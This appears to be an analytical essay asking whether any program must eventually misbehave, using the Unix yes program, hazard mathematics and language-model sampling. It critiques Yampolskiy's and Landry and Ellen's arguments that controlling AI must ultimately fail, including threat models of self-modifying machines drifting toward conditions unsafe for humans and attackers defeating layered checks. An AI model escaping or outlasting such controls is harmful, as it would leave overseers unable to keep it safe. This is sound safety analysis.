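# Whether a program that runs long enough must eventually misbehave: the Unix yes program and language models

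## The claim and what would count as testing it

Some writers on software and AI safety hold that any program is certain to do something undesired if it runs for long enough. The idea resembles Murphy's law, and some versions of it are stronger than others. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) wrote in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* that "every security system will eventually fail". An article in Mind Matters (2020) supports much the same conclusion by pointing out that people have brute-forced passwords, cloned credit cards, spoofed biometric systems and hijacked aeroplanes, and it claims that no safeguard has ever held for good. The programmer who blogs as yegor256 (2017) argued in *Any Program Has an Unlimited Number of Bugs* that all software, however stable, contains more undiscovered faults than anyone could count.

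Put exactly, the claim is that for every program, the probability of at least one misbehaviour tends to one as running time grows without limit. Write T for the step at which a program first misbehaves, and let T be infinite if it never does. Then the claim is:

P(T ≤ n) → 1 as n → ∞, for every program.

The proposed counterexample is yes, a Unix program that repeatedly prints "y" on its own line until someone stops it. If yes would never do anything else, however long it ran, then the claim that every program must eventually misbehave is false.

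### Programs, specifications and hazards

A run is one execution of a program, from some starting state and with whatever inputs arrive, until it stops, if it ever does. Judging a run requires a specification, which states what the program may and may not do. Misbehaviour is any output or action that breaks the specification.

A specification has to be fixed before anyone can judge whether a program misbehaves, as the dispute over yegor256's post shows. The post's example is a Java function that adds two whole numbers. Grishaev's *Does any program really have an unlimited number of bugs?* quotes and disputes the function's supposed bugs, which include having no user documentation, being unable to add three numbers and not storing earlier results. These are requests for a different function, and because such requests are unlimited, so are bugs in this sense. A more serious item on the list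 is overflow. Java stores such a number in 32 bits, so adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. That output is misbehaviour if the specification is "return the arithmetical sum", but correct if it is "return the sum as Java defines it for this type". Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* treats bugs as unexpected more or less by definition. Most programmers use the word this way, but it makes the verdict depend on what somebody had in mind, so the claim about all programs becomes very hard to test.

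Any program satisfies an empty specification, and any program fails an absurd one at its first step, so a counterexample means little unless its specification is demanding. The one for yes is about as demanding as a specification can be. According to the GNU manual entry for yes, the program, when run without arguments, prints "y" and a newline repeatedly until something kills it, and exits with an error code if it cannot write its output. Exactly one endless output satisfies that. The specification can still miss what a user wanted. People use yes to answer confirmation prompts automatically, and if one of those prompts offers to delete files the user wanted to keep, yes will answer "y" and the files will be lost, even though the program met its specification.

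Programs also differ in whether they use chance. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) defines a continuously running program as deterministic if its starting state and the inputs so far determine the contents of its memory at every stage. A random program also draws on a source of chance, so two runs with the same starting state and inputs can differ. The chance element usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic software that repeats its sequence when given the same starting number. Ladkin and colleagues point out that its output is still unpredictable for anyone with realistic resources. Treating that output as random is an idealisation, but usually a harmless one.

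Two quantities do most of the work in any argument about long runs. The hazard at step t, written h_t, is the chance that the first misbehaviour happens at that step, given that none has happened before it. The survival probability S_n is the chance that nothing has gone wrong up to step n:

S_n = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

In these terms, the claim is that S_n falls to zero for every program. But S_n can level off well above zero, depending on how the hazards add up. If every hazard is zero, it stays at one for ever. Many people find the claim obvious, perhaps because S_n can never rise.

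### How a language model produces text

Much of the recent interest in the claim comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, which write text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in the context, which is the text so far: the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the model has already written. From the context it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

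p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where z_i is the score of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and −10. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 88 percent, 12 percent and 1 in 3.7 million. The exponential function is positive for every number, so in exact arithmetic even the worst-scoring token keeps some chance, however small.

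The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. It stops when it draws the end token, which closes the response, or when it reaches a length limit the operator has set. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, or reduce it by excluding the least likely tokens before the draw. Either choice changes which texts the system can produce.

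In an agent, another program reads the model's text and carries out the commands in it, so a harmful action, such as deleting a database, begins as a sequence of tokens like any other.

### Four readings of the claim

People who say that every program eventually misbehaves may mean any of four things:

1. Every program misbehaves eventually as a mathematical object, that is, when each instruction does exactly what its definition requires.
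2. Every program misbehaves eventually on a physical machine.
3. Every program that draws its output at random from a language model misbehaves eventually.
4. Every system capable enough to count as AI misbehaves eventually.

The mathematical reading is a claim about all programs, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The yes program is a strong candidate. Endler's *A Little Story About the `yes` Unix Command* reprints the complete 1979 version, which is an endless loop around a single print instruction. The proof that this loop never prints anything else is short.

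A similar argument has appeared in the debate about superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that nobody can show a superintelligent system to be safe, since it could run any program and no method can establish the safety of arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that similar reasoning would make all programs unpredictable, whereas a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. A defender of the claim about running time could dismiss that example because the program stops at once. They could not dismiss yes for the same reason, because it keeps printing until it is stopped.

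But yes leaves the other readings open. It doesn't use a language model, nobody would call it AI, and a real computer running it can fail even though the program is correct. Ladkin and colleagues list some of the conditions a real system must meet to stay deterministic. Its hardware must have no intermittent faults, and its software must have no race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It must also have no persistent memory, such as a database, and no connection to anything with a clock. Hardly any working system meets all these conditions.

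Another difficulty with the physical reading is that no machine runs forever. In *Halting problem*, dskoll (2018), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, remarked that every program on Earth will eventually halt because the Sun will expand and destroy the planet. If such halting counts as misbehaviour, the claim is true of all machines and not very interesting. But if the specification permits outside interruption, as the manual entry for yes does, a machine may stop without ever having misbehaved. The claim then has to concern an imaginary machine that someone powers and repairs forever, and the relevant evidence is how often real components fail and whether the risk of failure persists after repairs.

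Whether a language model must eventually misbehave depends on its token probabilities, the rule for drawing tokens and the limit on length. A counterexample would be a program that draws from a model but cannot produce the forbidden output, or one whose chance of producing it at each step, given that it hasn't yet, shrinks so fast that the probability of never producing it stays above zero.

The reading about capable AI depends on different premises. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that opens with a 2024 remark by Yampolskiy, concerns a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. The essay suggests that if only a tiny fraction of the available modifications are safe, the machine will eventually end up on an unsafe path. It acknowledges that no machine will really run forever and uses the endless one as an idealisation, much as engineers use the ideal heat engine.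 Because yes is an unchanging loop, it is not a counterexample to this argument. It is a reason not to infer that AI will fail from the general claim that all programs eventually fail, so the conclusion about AI needs a premise specifically about AI.

Observation alone cannot settle any of these readings, because the claim is about what happens as running time grows without bound. A program that has run for ten years without a fault may still be certain to fail later, and one program's failure on its first day doesn't show that every other program must fail. A test has to establish how the hazards behave over time, by proof where possible and otherwise by measuring them and arguing why the measured pattern should continue.

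### What chance means when nothing is random

A deterministic program's starting state and inputs determine whether it misbehaves by step n. Once they are fixed, the objective chance of misbehaviour is zero or one, so it may seem odd to speak of the probability that the program fails. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes a Mars probe in which one software module used pounds as its unit of force while the rest of the spacecraft used newtons. The module was wrong from the start, so with that flight's inputs the chance of failure had been one since launch, although the error came to light only when the probe had to enter orbit.

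Even if nothing in a program is random, its inputs may be. Ladkin and colleagues explain that if a program succeeds on some inputs and fails on others, and the inputs arrive with known frequencies, one can ask how often it will fail.

Probability can also describe ignorance of something already settled. Ladkin and colleagues compare the case to guessing how many orange Smarties are in a jar. The number is fixed, but the players don't know it, and the odds at which each would bet measure a personal probability, or degree of belief, which can lie anywhere between zero and one. The essayist Gwern uses probability in this sense in *On the Unreliability of Programs*, reporting that every line of code Gwern has written had at least a one-in-trillions chance of being wrong in some important way. This attitude is sensible, and it covers doubts about the hardware and the surrounding world as well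 as the code.

Doubt about whether a program is correct does not, however, grow into certainty of failure just because the program keeps running. Suppose an engineer believes with probability q that a program will never misbehave. Then for every n, however large,

P(T ≤ n) ≤ 1 − q.

If the engineer starts with a probability q of 0.99 that the program never fails, the engineer's probability of a failure stays at or below 0.01 whether the program runs for a second or a billion years. It can approach one only if q starts at zero, which amounts to assuming that the program must eventually fail. The engineer therefore can't establish that claim from ignorance alone.

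### Eventually, soon and must

Even where the probability of failure does tend to one, the wait can be very short or extremely long. Microsoft's *one in a million is next tuesday* (2004) recounts an engineer's work on the operating system DOS 4. The engineer had dismissed a possible cause of a bug as a one-in-a-million coincidence, and the system's architect, Gordon Letwin, replied, "In our business, one in a million is next Tuesday". Processors then ran at 4.77 million cycles a second, so a fault with a one-in-a-million chance at every cycle would occur nearly five times a second. By contrast, a fault with a 1 in 10^30 chance at each step, on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, would take about 32 trillion years on average to occur, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Both faults are certain in the limit, but operators have no reason to worry about the second.

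An event with probability one does not have to happen. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the chance that heads never comes up is zero, because (1/2)^n approaches zero as n grows. Yet an endless row of tails is as possible as any other particular sequence, so mathematicians say that heads comes up "almost surely". Likewise, a language model whose hazard never drops below some fixed positive number will almost surely misbehave, but there is no step at which it must unless the hazard at some step equals one. A faulty deterministic program, given inputs that lead it to the fault, must fail. If the fault lies at step 40,000, the program runs for 39,999 steps with no risk of failure and then fails.

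## When a small chance at each step adds up to certainty

A run can face some risk at every step for ever and still have a good chance of never failing. The outcome depends on the sum of the hazards. If every hazard is below one, then

S_n → 0 exactly when h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + … = ∞.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For every number x between 0 and 1, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). Applying this to each factor of the survival probability gives

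S_n = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n) ≤ e^(−(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)).

The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the right-hand side falls to zero and S_n falls with it.

If the sum is finite, then after some step N the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance that a run fails after reaching step N is at most this remainder, so more than half of the runs that reach step N never fail. Some runs do reach it, because S_N is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Therefore, a positive share of all runs never fails.

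The condition that every hazard is below one matters because no run can get past a step whose hazard equals one. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved the rule, including this exception, in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. They studied when a program that writes text token by token is sure to stop, so their event is the appearance of the end token, but the proof works equally well for misbehaviour. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, reached the same mathematics by asking how a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive could last for ever. Its chance of surviving each further year must approach one quickly enough.

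### Why the steps need not be independent

Textbooks often prove results of this kind with the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which concern an endless sequence of events A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on:

- First lemma: if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen.
- Second lemma: if the probabilities have an infinite sum and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

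Events are independent if learning which of the others happened never changes the chance of any one of them. The second lemma is false without that condition. For example, suppose a program tosses a fair coin once, at the start, then misbehaves at every step if it lands heads and never misbehaves if it lands tails. Before the toss, the chance of misbehaviour at any given step is one half, so the probabilities sum to infinity. Yet the program has a one-half chance of never misbehaving, because the single toss determines what happens at every step.

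Hazards give the right answer for this program. The first hazard is one half. A run that survives the first step must have tossed tails, so every later hazard is zero. The hazards sum to one half, and the survival probability stays at one half. This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. S_n is the chance of surviving step 1, times the chance of surviving step 2 given that the run survived step 1, and so on. Multiplying conditional chances this way is valid however closely the events depend on one another.

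To show that a program must eventually fail, one has to look at its chance of failing at each step given that it hasn't failed yet. This chance, called the hazard, can be very hard to calculate exactly, because it averages over every history that a surviving run might have had. Du and colleagues use a lower bound instead. If the chance of an event at step t is at least f(t) whatever happened before, and the numbers f(t) sum to infinity, the event happens with probability 1. The proof that an unrestricted language model eventually produces every output uses a lower bound of this kind.

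### Four programs with different hazards

If a program that has not yet misbehaved has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so at each step, its chance of completing n steps without misbehaving is (1 − 0.000001)^n. That chance falls to one half after about 693,000 steps. After ten million steps, only about one run in 22,000 has not misbehaved.

A second program has hazard 1/(t+1) at step t, starting from t = 1, so that its hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving step t is t/(t+1), and nearly everything cancels when the factors are multiplied:

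S_N = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N+1) = 1/(N+1).

Failure has probability 1 even though the chance of failing at each step shrinks towards zero. Half of the runs fail at the first step and 99 percent fail within 99 steps, but the few remaining runs last so long that the average time to failure is infinite.

If the hazard is 1/(t+1)² instead, the chance of surviving step t is t(t+2)/(t+1)², and the product comes to

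S_N = (N+2) / (2(N+1)),

which falls towards one half and never goes below it. A quarter of the runs fail at the first step, another quarter fail at some point in the rest of time, and half never fail at all. The last program has hazard zero, and none of its runs fail.

| Hazard at step t | Sum of all hazards | No failure in 1,000 steps | No failure in 1,000,000 steps | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
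| 1/1,000,000 | infinite | 99.9% | 36.8% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1) | infinite | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1)² | about 0.645 | 50.05% | 50.00005% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The program with the constant hazard is certain to fail eventually, while the one with hazard 1/(t+1)² has a 50% chance of never failing. After a thousand steps, though, the first program looks nearly perfect, and far better than the second.

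The program with hazard 1/(t+1)² is at risk at every step, yet its chance of lasting for ever is between zero and one. This refutes the argument, which people sometimes make, that any risk at all will catch up with you given unlimited time. Du and colleagues give a similar example, a toy neural network whose chance of stopping is always positive but shrinks exponentially, so that it has about a 30 percent chance of running for ever.

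### Monkeys at typewriters

The best-known example of a constant hazard is the infinite monkey theorem, which says that a monkey pressing typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type the complete works of Shakespeare. The proof divides the typing into consecutive blocks, each as long as the target text. If the keyboard has K keys and the text has L characters, each block matches the text with probability 1/K^L, whatever the monkey typed before. This probability may be tiny, but it is the same for every block, so the hazards sum to infinity.

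Woodcock and Falletta, in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), calculated how long this would take. They assumed that a chimpanzee has 30 keys and presses one a second over a working life of a billion seconds, a little over 30 years. Typing "Bananas" takes about 22 billion keystrokes on average, so one chimpanzee has roughly a 5 percent chance of typing it before it dies. A permanent workforce of 200,000 chimpanzees, typing until the heat death of the universe in an assumed 10^100 years, would almost certainly produce the 23 characters of "I chimp, therefore I am" but would almost certainly fail to produce the children's book *Curious George*, which has about 1,800 words. Typing Shakespeare takes about 10^7,448,366 keystrokes on average, and the workforce's chance of doing it before the heat death is about 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254.

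Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite theorem is misleading in a finite universe. That's fair for Shakespeare, though the theorem still holds because it is only about the limit. But a harmful output can be much closer in length to "Bananas" than to *Hamlet*. A given eight-character command would take about 656 billion random keystrokes on the same keyboard, and a machine typing a billion characters a second would produce it in about eleven minutes.

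The theorem also assumes that the monkey's chance of pressing each key stays the same. If the monkey became more likely to press S with every page, and its chance of pressing any other key fell fast enough, it might well never type a line of Shakespeare.

### How fast precautions have to grow

Keeping a hazard on a falling path for ever sounds hopelessly expensive, but under one assumption it is surprisingly cheap. Suppose that a program proposes a harmful action at every step, and that k independent checks each miss it one time in ten. The action gets through with probability 10^(−k), so the error rate falls exponentially with the effort spent on checking. Now let the operator use

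k = 2 log₁₀(t+1)

checks at step t, rounded up to a whole number. The hazard is then at most 10^(−2 log₁₀(t+1)) = 1/(t+1)², and at least half of all runs never fail. The operator needs 6 checks around the thousandth step, 12 around the millionth and 24 around the trillionth. On a machine that takes a billion steps a second, 32 years of running would bring the number to 36.

Not every logarithm will do. With half as many checks, log₁₀(t+1), the hazard is roughly 1/(t+1) and failure is almost sure again.

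Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved the general version for someone who hopes to live for ever by keeping copies of themselves. If each copy has a chance µ of perishing in a given period, and survivors replace the lost copies at once, then keeping log_a(t) copies at time t gives a nonzero chance of lasting for ever, whenever the base a lies between 1 and 1/µ. They also point out that if a single copy's risk falls like 1/t, one extra copy is enough, because the chance of both perishing in the same period falls like 1/t². Eubanks had considered a faster schedule, adding one hard drive a year. Even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year, the data has about a 29 percent chance of lasting for ever.

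All of this depends on the copies, or the checks, failing independently. Partial dependence does little harm. Sandberg and Armstrong calculate that if half of the copies always fail together, roughly twice as many copies make up for it. But extra copies don't protect against a danger that destroys them all at once, such as the giant comet in Eubanks's example. If the yearly chance of such a comet is a fixed ε, the chance that any copy survives n years is at most (1 − ε)^n, however many hard drives there are on the planet. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice, and note that the universe may eventually be unable to store information at all.

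In a system of checks, a shared blind spot sets a minimum hazard, as the comet does. If one harmful action in a billion would get past every check that anyone could build, adding more checks cannot bring the hazard below that. So a general argument that some system must eventually fail has to explain why its hazards stay high enough to sum to infinity, and the simplest explanation is that they never fall below some fixed level above zero.

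### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's 2018 claim that every security system will eventually fail goes back to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke. The paper calls the claim the "Fundamental Theorem of Security" and adds, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."

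The paper supports the theorem with historical examples. Alongside picked locks, prison escapes and counterfeit money, it lists AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and generalises that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. But several of the entries have little to do with running time. The first is the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that was unable to solve real-world problems from the start. Even a long list of genuine breakdowns would show only that the hazards were above zero, not whether they were shrinking. The advice to wait longer has a similar weakness, because half of all systems with hazard 1/(t+1)² would never fail, and a believer in the theorem could keep giving their owners the same advice for ever.

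Yampolskiy's better argument is about attackers. In *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he grants that defenders can keep up for a while. But he argues that they will lose once the attacker is a far more intelligent machine, because they have an infinite surface to defend and the attacker needs only one way in. If attackers improve as fast as the defence does, their chance of success each year need not fall, which is a reason to expect a floor under it. The argument doesn't apply to a program that nobody is trying to subvert.

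In the same conversation, Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligent AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Such a system would keep learning, modifying itself and meeting hostile people, and it would have to run for a century or more without a serious bug, with no second chance. He repeated the comparison on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), and said he was trying to publish more proofs of impossibility.

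The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it looks. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion because the machine must do work without drawing energy from outside. But the operators of a safety mechanism can keep adding checks, people and computing power, and the calculation with logarithms shows that these additions can be modest under favourable conditions. Yampolskiy would need a law that rules out permanent safety as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, and the analogy doesn't supply one.

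Yampolskiy also argues that formal proof might make a system 99.9 percent safe, and that exponentially more resources would bring it closer to 100 percent but never all the way. In this argument, a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would therefore still run into trouble. If 99.9 percent is the reliability of each decision, trouble arrives within about a microsecond. But the total risk can be very small even if safety never reaches 100 percent. The system would make about 3.2 × 10^18 decisions in a century. Using 21 independent checks that each miss one error in ten would cut the hazard to 10^−21 per decision, and the chance of any failure in the whole century would then be about 0.3 percent.

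The word "exponentially" may matter more than the missing last fraction of a percent. Suppose each tenfold cut in errors takes ten times as much effort as the one before. Then holding the hazard to 1/(t+1)² takes effort that grows like (t+1)², reaching about a trillion times the starting unit by the millionth step, and no operator could keep that up. With independent checks, each tenfold cut takes only one more check. People would have to measure whether supervising advanced AI is closer to the first case or the second, and so far the argument has gone on without that measurement.

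Yampolskiy also points out that proof-checkers are software that must itself be verified, and that mathematicians have found mistakes in theorems they had trusted for centuries. This is a good reason never to be completely sure of a proof. But if a program doesn't change, that doubt doesn't grow the longer it runs. Self-modifying software is different because every new version needs a new proof, which can contain a new mistake.

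Yampolskiy accepts the distinction. On the podcast, he says that engineers can verify small deterministic programs but don't know how to verify software that keeps rewriting itself. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he calls an unchanging program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable and safe. He therefore does not hold that every program must misbehave, though the slogan about security systems may suggest otherwise. The paper also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who objects that calling safe AI impossible is a generalisation about every approach anyone will ever think of. One counterexample would therefore refute that claim too.

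Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), offered a more constructive reply. He suggested that developers might raise a system's intelligence in small stages and use the systems they already trust to keep each new stage aligned with human wishes. Yampolskiy answered that more steps and more agents bring more possibilities for error. That is true, but the chances of error over an endless series of stages can still have a finite sum. Perry's proposal would have to make each stage safer than the last by a sufficient margin, and Yampolskiy would have to give some reason why that can't happen. Yampolskiy also doubts that "aligned" has a clear meaning when people disagree and change their minds. That is a problem with the specification, and it exists however long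 the system runs.

### A machine that keeps changing itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up Landry's reasoning, do offer a reason. They argue that few of the paths open to the self-modifying machine in Ellen's *Designing for perpetual control* are safe for human life, which is fragile and depends on conditions the machine can do without. Engineers can build in mechanisms that correct harmful changes, but Ellen argues that evolutionary dynamics will defeat these mechanisms.

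The premise that safe paths are scarce doesn't by itself set a floor on the chance of failure at each step, because bad options can be numerous and still rarely be taken. Almost every random edit to a computer program would break it, yet programmers edit programs without breaking most of them. The argument also relies on selection. Parts and pieces of code that help themselves persist and spread will become more common, whether or not anybody intended it. Landry and Ellen add that machines and living things need different surroundings. Making and running hardware can require temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. If so, selection pushes the machine towards conditions in which humans can't live, and this pressure doesn't weaken with time.

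Mathematics supports a version of this. Suppose the machine has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Du and colleagues prove that a text-writing program of this type stops with probability one exactly when every state it can reach has some path to stopping. Replacing "stopping" with "doing something unsafe" gives a result close to what Landry and Ellen want. If every reachable state has some path to unsafe behavior, then each safe state has a positive chance of leading to it within a fixed number of steps. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is a floor.

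Under the theorem, a designer who wanted the machine to stay safe for ever would have to give it a set of safe states that it can never leave. Ellen doubts that anyone could build such a set, and asks whether keeping the important control code stable would be enough when hidden changes elsewhere might add up to an unsafe machine. The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that keeps adding memory and safeguards, because it has no fixed number of states. Its chance of misbehaving at each step could in principle keep falling for ever.

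A reader commenting on the essay objected that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same reasoning would condemn human civilisation with or without AI. The reader added that greater intelligence increases both the dangers and the power to deal with them, and that nobody knows which will grow faster. Eubanks's analysis allows either outcome. A single system that cannot multiply can last only by predicting its environment better and better, which can reduce hazards, but Eubanks finds that this strategy runs into problems once the system can modify itself.

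Other critics deny that selection must overcome restraint. Evolution gave children a tendency to listen to their elders and gave AI systems no such tendency, but designers may be able to build one in deliberately. Human societies have also maintained restraints that required sacrifice for many generations. Landry and Ellen reply that restraint has to hold everywhere in a large population of machine parts, because a few exceptions would be enough to do the damage. That reply is strong if the exceptions arise independently and nothing removes them, but much weaker if the rest of the population can detect and stop them.

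Ellen sometimes stops short of calling disaster inevitable. *The Control Problem*, Ellen's essay on Landry's argument, says that safe long-term AI *could* be "the perpetual motion machine of our time", but adds that flying machines and moon rockets once seemed impossible too. *Designing for perpetual control* gives the practical period as hundreds of years. Over that period, the size of the hazard matters more than the eventual certainty of disaster. A constant hazard of one in a thousand per year gives an even chance of disaster within about 693 years. At one in a million per year, the chance over 500 years is about 0.05 percent. Either hazard makes disaster certain if time is unlimited, and the essay gives no estimate to show which is closer to the truth.

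## The yes program as a proof that some software never misbehaves

The yes program provably has a hazard of zero at every step, as long as the machine running it works correctly, and the proof is short.

### What yes is for

*The Trivial Program “yes”* (Montfort, 2012) describes yes as a way to avoid sitting through a long installation and pressing "y" at every question. This use relies on pipes, which Ken Thompson added to Unix in 1973 to pass one program's output to another as input. The command `yes | sh install.sh` gives an installation script as many "y" lines as it reads. When the script finishes, the pipe breaks and yes stops.

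Thompson also wrote yes, and Endler dates the first version to 10 January 1979. The program appeared in Version 7 Unix, according to *YES(1)* (2014), its manual entry in FreeBSD, a present-day descendant of Unix. In an early Berkeley manual page, which rtfmp reproduces, the section for known bugs contains only the word "Boring."

### The proof

Montfort gives a minimal version in the language C. Its working part is a loop:

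    while (1)
      {
        printf("y\n");
      }

Here `\n` stands for a newline, and C treats the condition `1` as always true, so the loop has no exit.

The specification consists of a correctness condition and a progress condition. For correctness, the output so far must at every moment be a prefix, meaning an initial stretch, of the endless text

y, newline, y, newline, y, newline, …

Progress requires the output to keep growing for as long as the system accepts it. Without this condition, a program that printed nothing would pass.

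The proof is by mathematical induction on the number of passes through the loop. After zero passes the output is empty, and an empty text is a prefix of any text. If the output after k passes is k copies of "y, newline", the next pass adds one more copy and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the output after k + 1 passes is k + 1 copies. The output after k passes is therefore k copies for every k. In the middle of a pass, the output may be k copies followed by a lone "y", which is also a prefix of the endless repetition of "y, newline". Each pass adds two characters, so the program also makes progress.

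The proof assumes that the machine executes each instruction as C defines it and that all of `printf`'s output arrives intact. A bit flip or a full disk can break these assumptions, but a long running time alone cannot, because the proof covers every k.

The version that most Linux users run is longer. MacKenzie and Bushnell (1991) joked by email that the GNU project's yes had 17 lines of copyright notice and 16 lines of source, and it has grown since, mostly for speed. In GNU's 2018 source, the program first fills a block of memory, the buffer, with copies of "y" followed by a newline. On Endler's computer the standard buffer size was 1,024 bytes, enough for 512 copies. The program sends the whole buffer to the operating system repeatedly until a write fails, then reports the error and exits. The operating system may accept only part of the buffer, so a helper function sends the remainder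 before the loop repeats.

To prove this version correct, let N be the number of bytes sent so far, and let p be the position in the buffer of the next byte to send, counting from zero. Three statements are true when the loop starts, and they remain true after every byte:

- The buffer alternates between "y" and newline, starting with "y".
- N and p are both even or both odd.
- The output so far is a correct prefix.

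Nothing changes the buffer once it is full. Sending a byte raises both N and p by one, so they remain both even or both odd. This is still true when p goes back from 1,024 to 0 at the end of the buffer, because 1,024 is even. If N is even, the next byte should be "y", and it is, because p is also even and the even positions all contain "y". If N is odd, the next byte should be a newline, and it is, because p is also odd and the odd positions all contain newlines.

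### The bugs that yes has had

GNU's yes once broke the condition on N and p. In March 2015, *'yes' surprisingly slow* (Brady, 2015) proposed the buffer to speed the program up. The next release, coreutils 8.24, had a bug, fixed by GNU in June 2016, that treated every write as if the system had taken the whole buffer. If the system had taken an odd number of bytes, the loop would have started again at position 0 with N odd, and the output would have contained "yy". FreeBSD's programmers seem to have met the same problem. *MFC r319897-r319898, r319904*, by the developer kevans, records that they raised the speed from about 20 to about 600 megabytes a second and then changed the program again to "handle partial writes".

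Another bug affects the version of yes in BusyBox, a compact set of Unix tools. In some environments, the program can keep running after its output has nowhere to go. Wichmann (2025), in *putchar not returning EOF even though ferror is set*, traced this to the program checking for errors only when it writes the newline. With a 1,024-byte buffer and a two-byte line, the buffer never fills up when the program writes the newline, so it misses the error. The bug doesn't cause wrong output, but GNU's specification includes exiting on failure, so a program with this bug would violate it.

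These faults in yes don't show that every program must misbehave if it runs long enough. A corrected version is a different program from the faulty one, and it can still be a counterexample. Running for a long time didn't cause the faulty version's mistake either. The mistake was there on the first run, and on a system that always accepted the whole buffer, the program would never have printed a wrong character.

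What the history does support is a warning about change. The current version, which GNU coreutils released in 2026, lets the operating system read the program's memory directly instead of copying it, and on one machine this raised the speed from about 12 to 175 gigabytes a second. The proof for the 2018 version doesn't carry over. Someone would also have to show that nothing alters those pages of memory while the system is still reading them. (The new speed may not last. Funk (2026) found that a proposed security change to Linux makes the program about ten times slower, which is annoying but not misbehaviour, because the specification sets no speed.)

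### Invariants and repeating states

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If an invariant implies the specification, the program can never break the specification. The hard part is usually finding an invariant that is strong enough. For the GNU version, "the output so far is correct" would not have worked by itself, because past output doesn't determine which byte the program will send next, so the proof also needed the condition on N and p.

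Another method can prove that a program never misbehaves if the program is deterministic, closed (it receives no input) and has finitely many states. A state includes everything that affects what the program does next, which means the contents of its memory and its place in the code, but not the output it has already produced. If there are M possible states, at least one must occur twice among the first M + 1. Because the program is deterministic, it does the same thing after the second occurrence as it did after the first, so it repeats the steps between them for ever. A program that has not misbehaved by the time a state recurs will therefore never misbehave.

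When the system always accepts the whole buffer, GNU's loop returns to its starting state after 1,024 bytes, so checking those bytes is enough to show whether it ever misbehaves. The method also works when the system accepts only part of the buffer, but then one has to check every possible response. From each position, the system might accept any number of the remaining bytes, which makes 524,800 cases, and a computer could check them in a moment.

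Enumerating every state soon becomes infeasible for bigger programs, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, the written version of a conference talk, explains that the worst-case difficulty of verifying programs in general grows with the number of states. If someone can find an invariant, as in the proof for yes, enumeration is unnecessary.

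### Programs that fail at a fixed step

The following program looks very much like yes:

    count = 0
    repeat for ever:
        count = count + 1
        if count = 10^18, print "n"
        otherwise, print "y"

Suppose a version of yes prints "n" when its line count reaches 10^18. At a billion lines a second, it would print only "y" for nearly 32 years before that happened. Anyone who tried to prove the program correct would find the fault at once, because "every line so far was y" stops being true when the count goes from 10^18 − 1 to 10^18.

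In this example the fault is visible in the code, but often it isn't. Wolfram examined how Turing machines, which are minimal computers that move along a tape, reading and rewriting symbols according to a fixed table, add 1 to a number. One machine with three internal states is right for every input from 0 to 6 but turns 7 into 9. Another is right up to 14 but turns 15 into 20, and a machine with four states is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Each calculation is short, so the machines fail because of particular inputs and not because they run for a long time. But if someone gives such a machine 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, it becomes a long-running program that fails at a fixed point.

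An example from Wolfram's section on mathematics is even more misleading. Every prime except 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Suppose a program goes through the primes in order and prints "y" at each one, unless the primes so far with remainder 1 outnumber those with remainder 2, in which case it prints "n". It would print "y" more than 23 billion times before printing its first "n" at the 23,338,590,792nd prime, a number that appears nowhere in its code.

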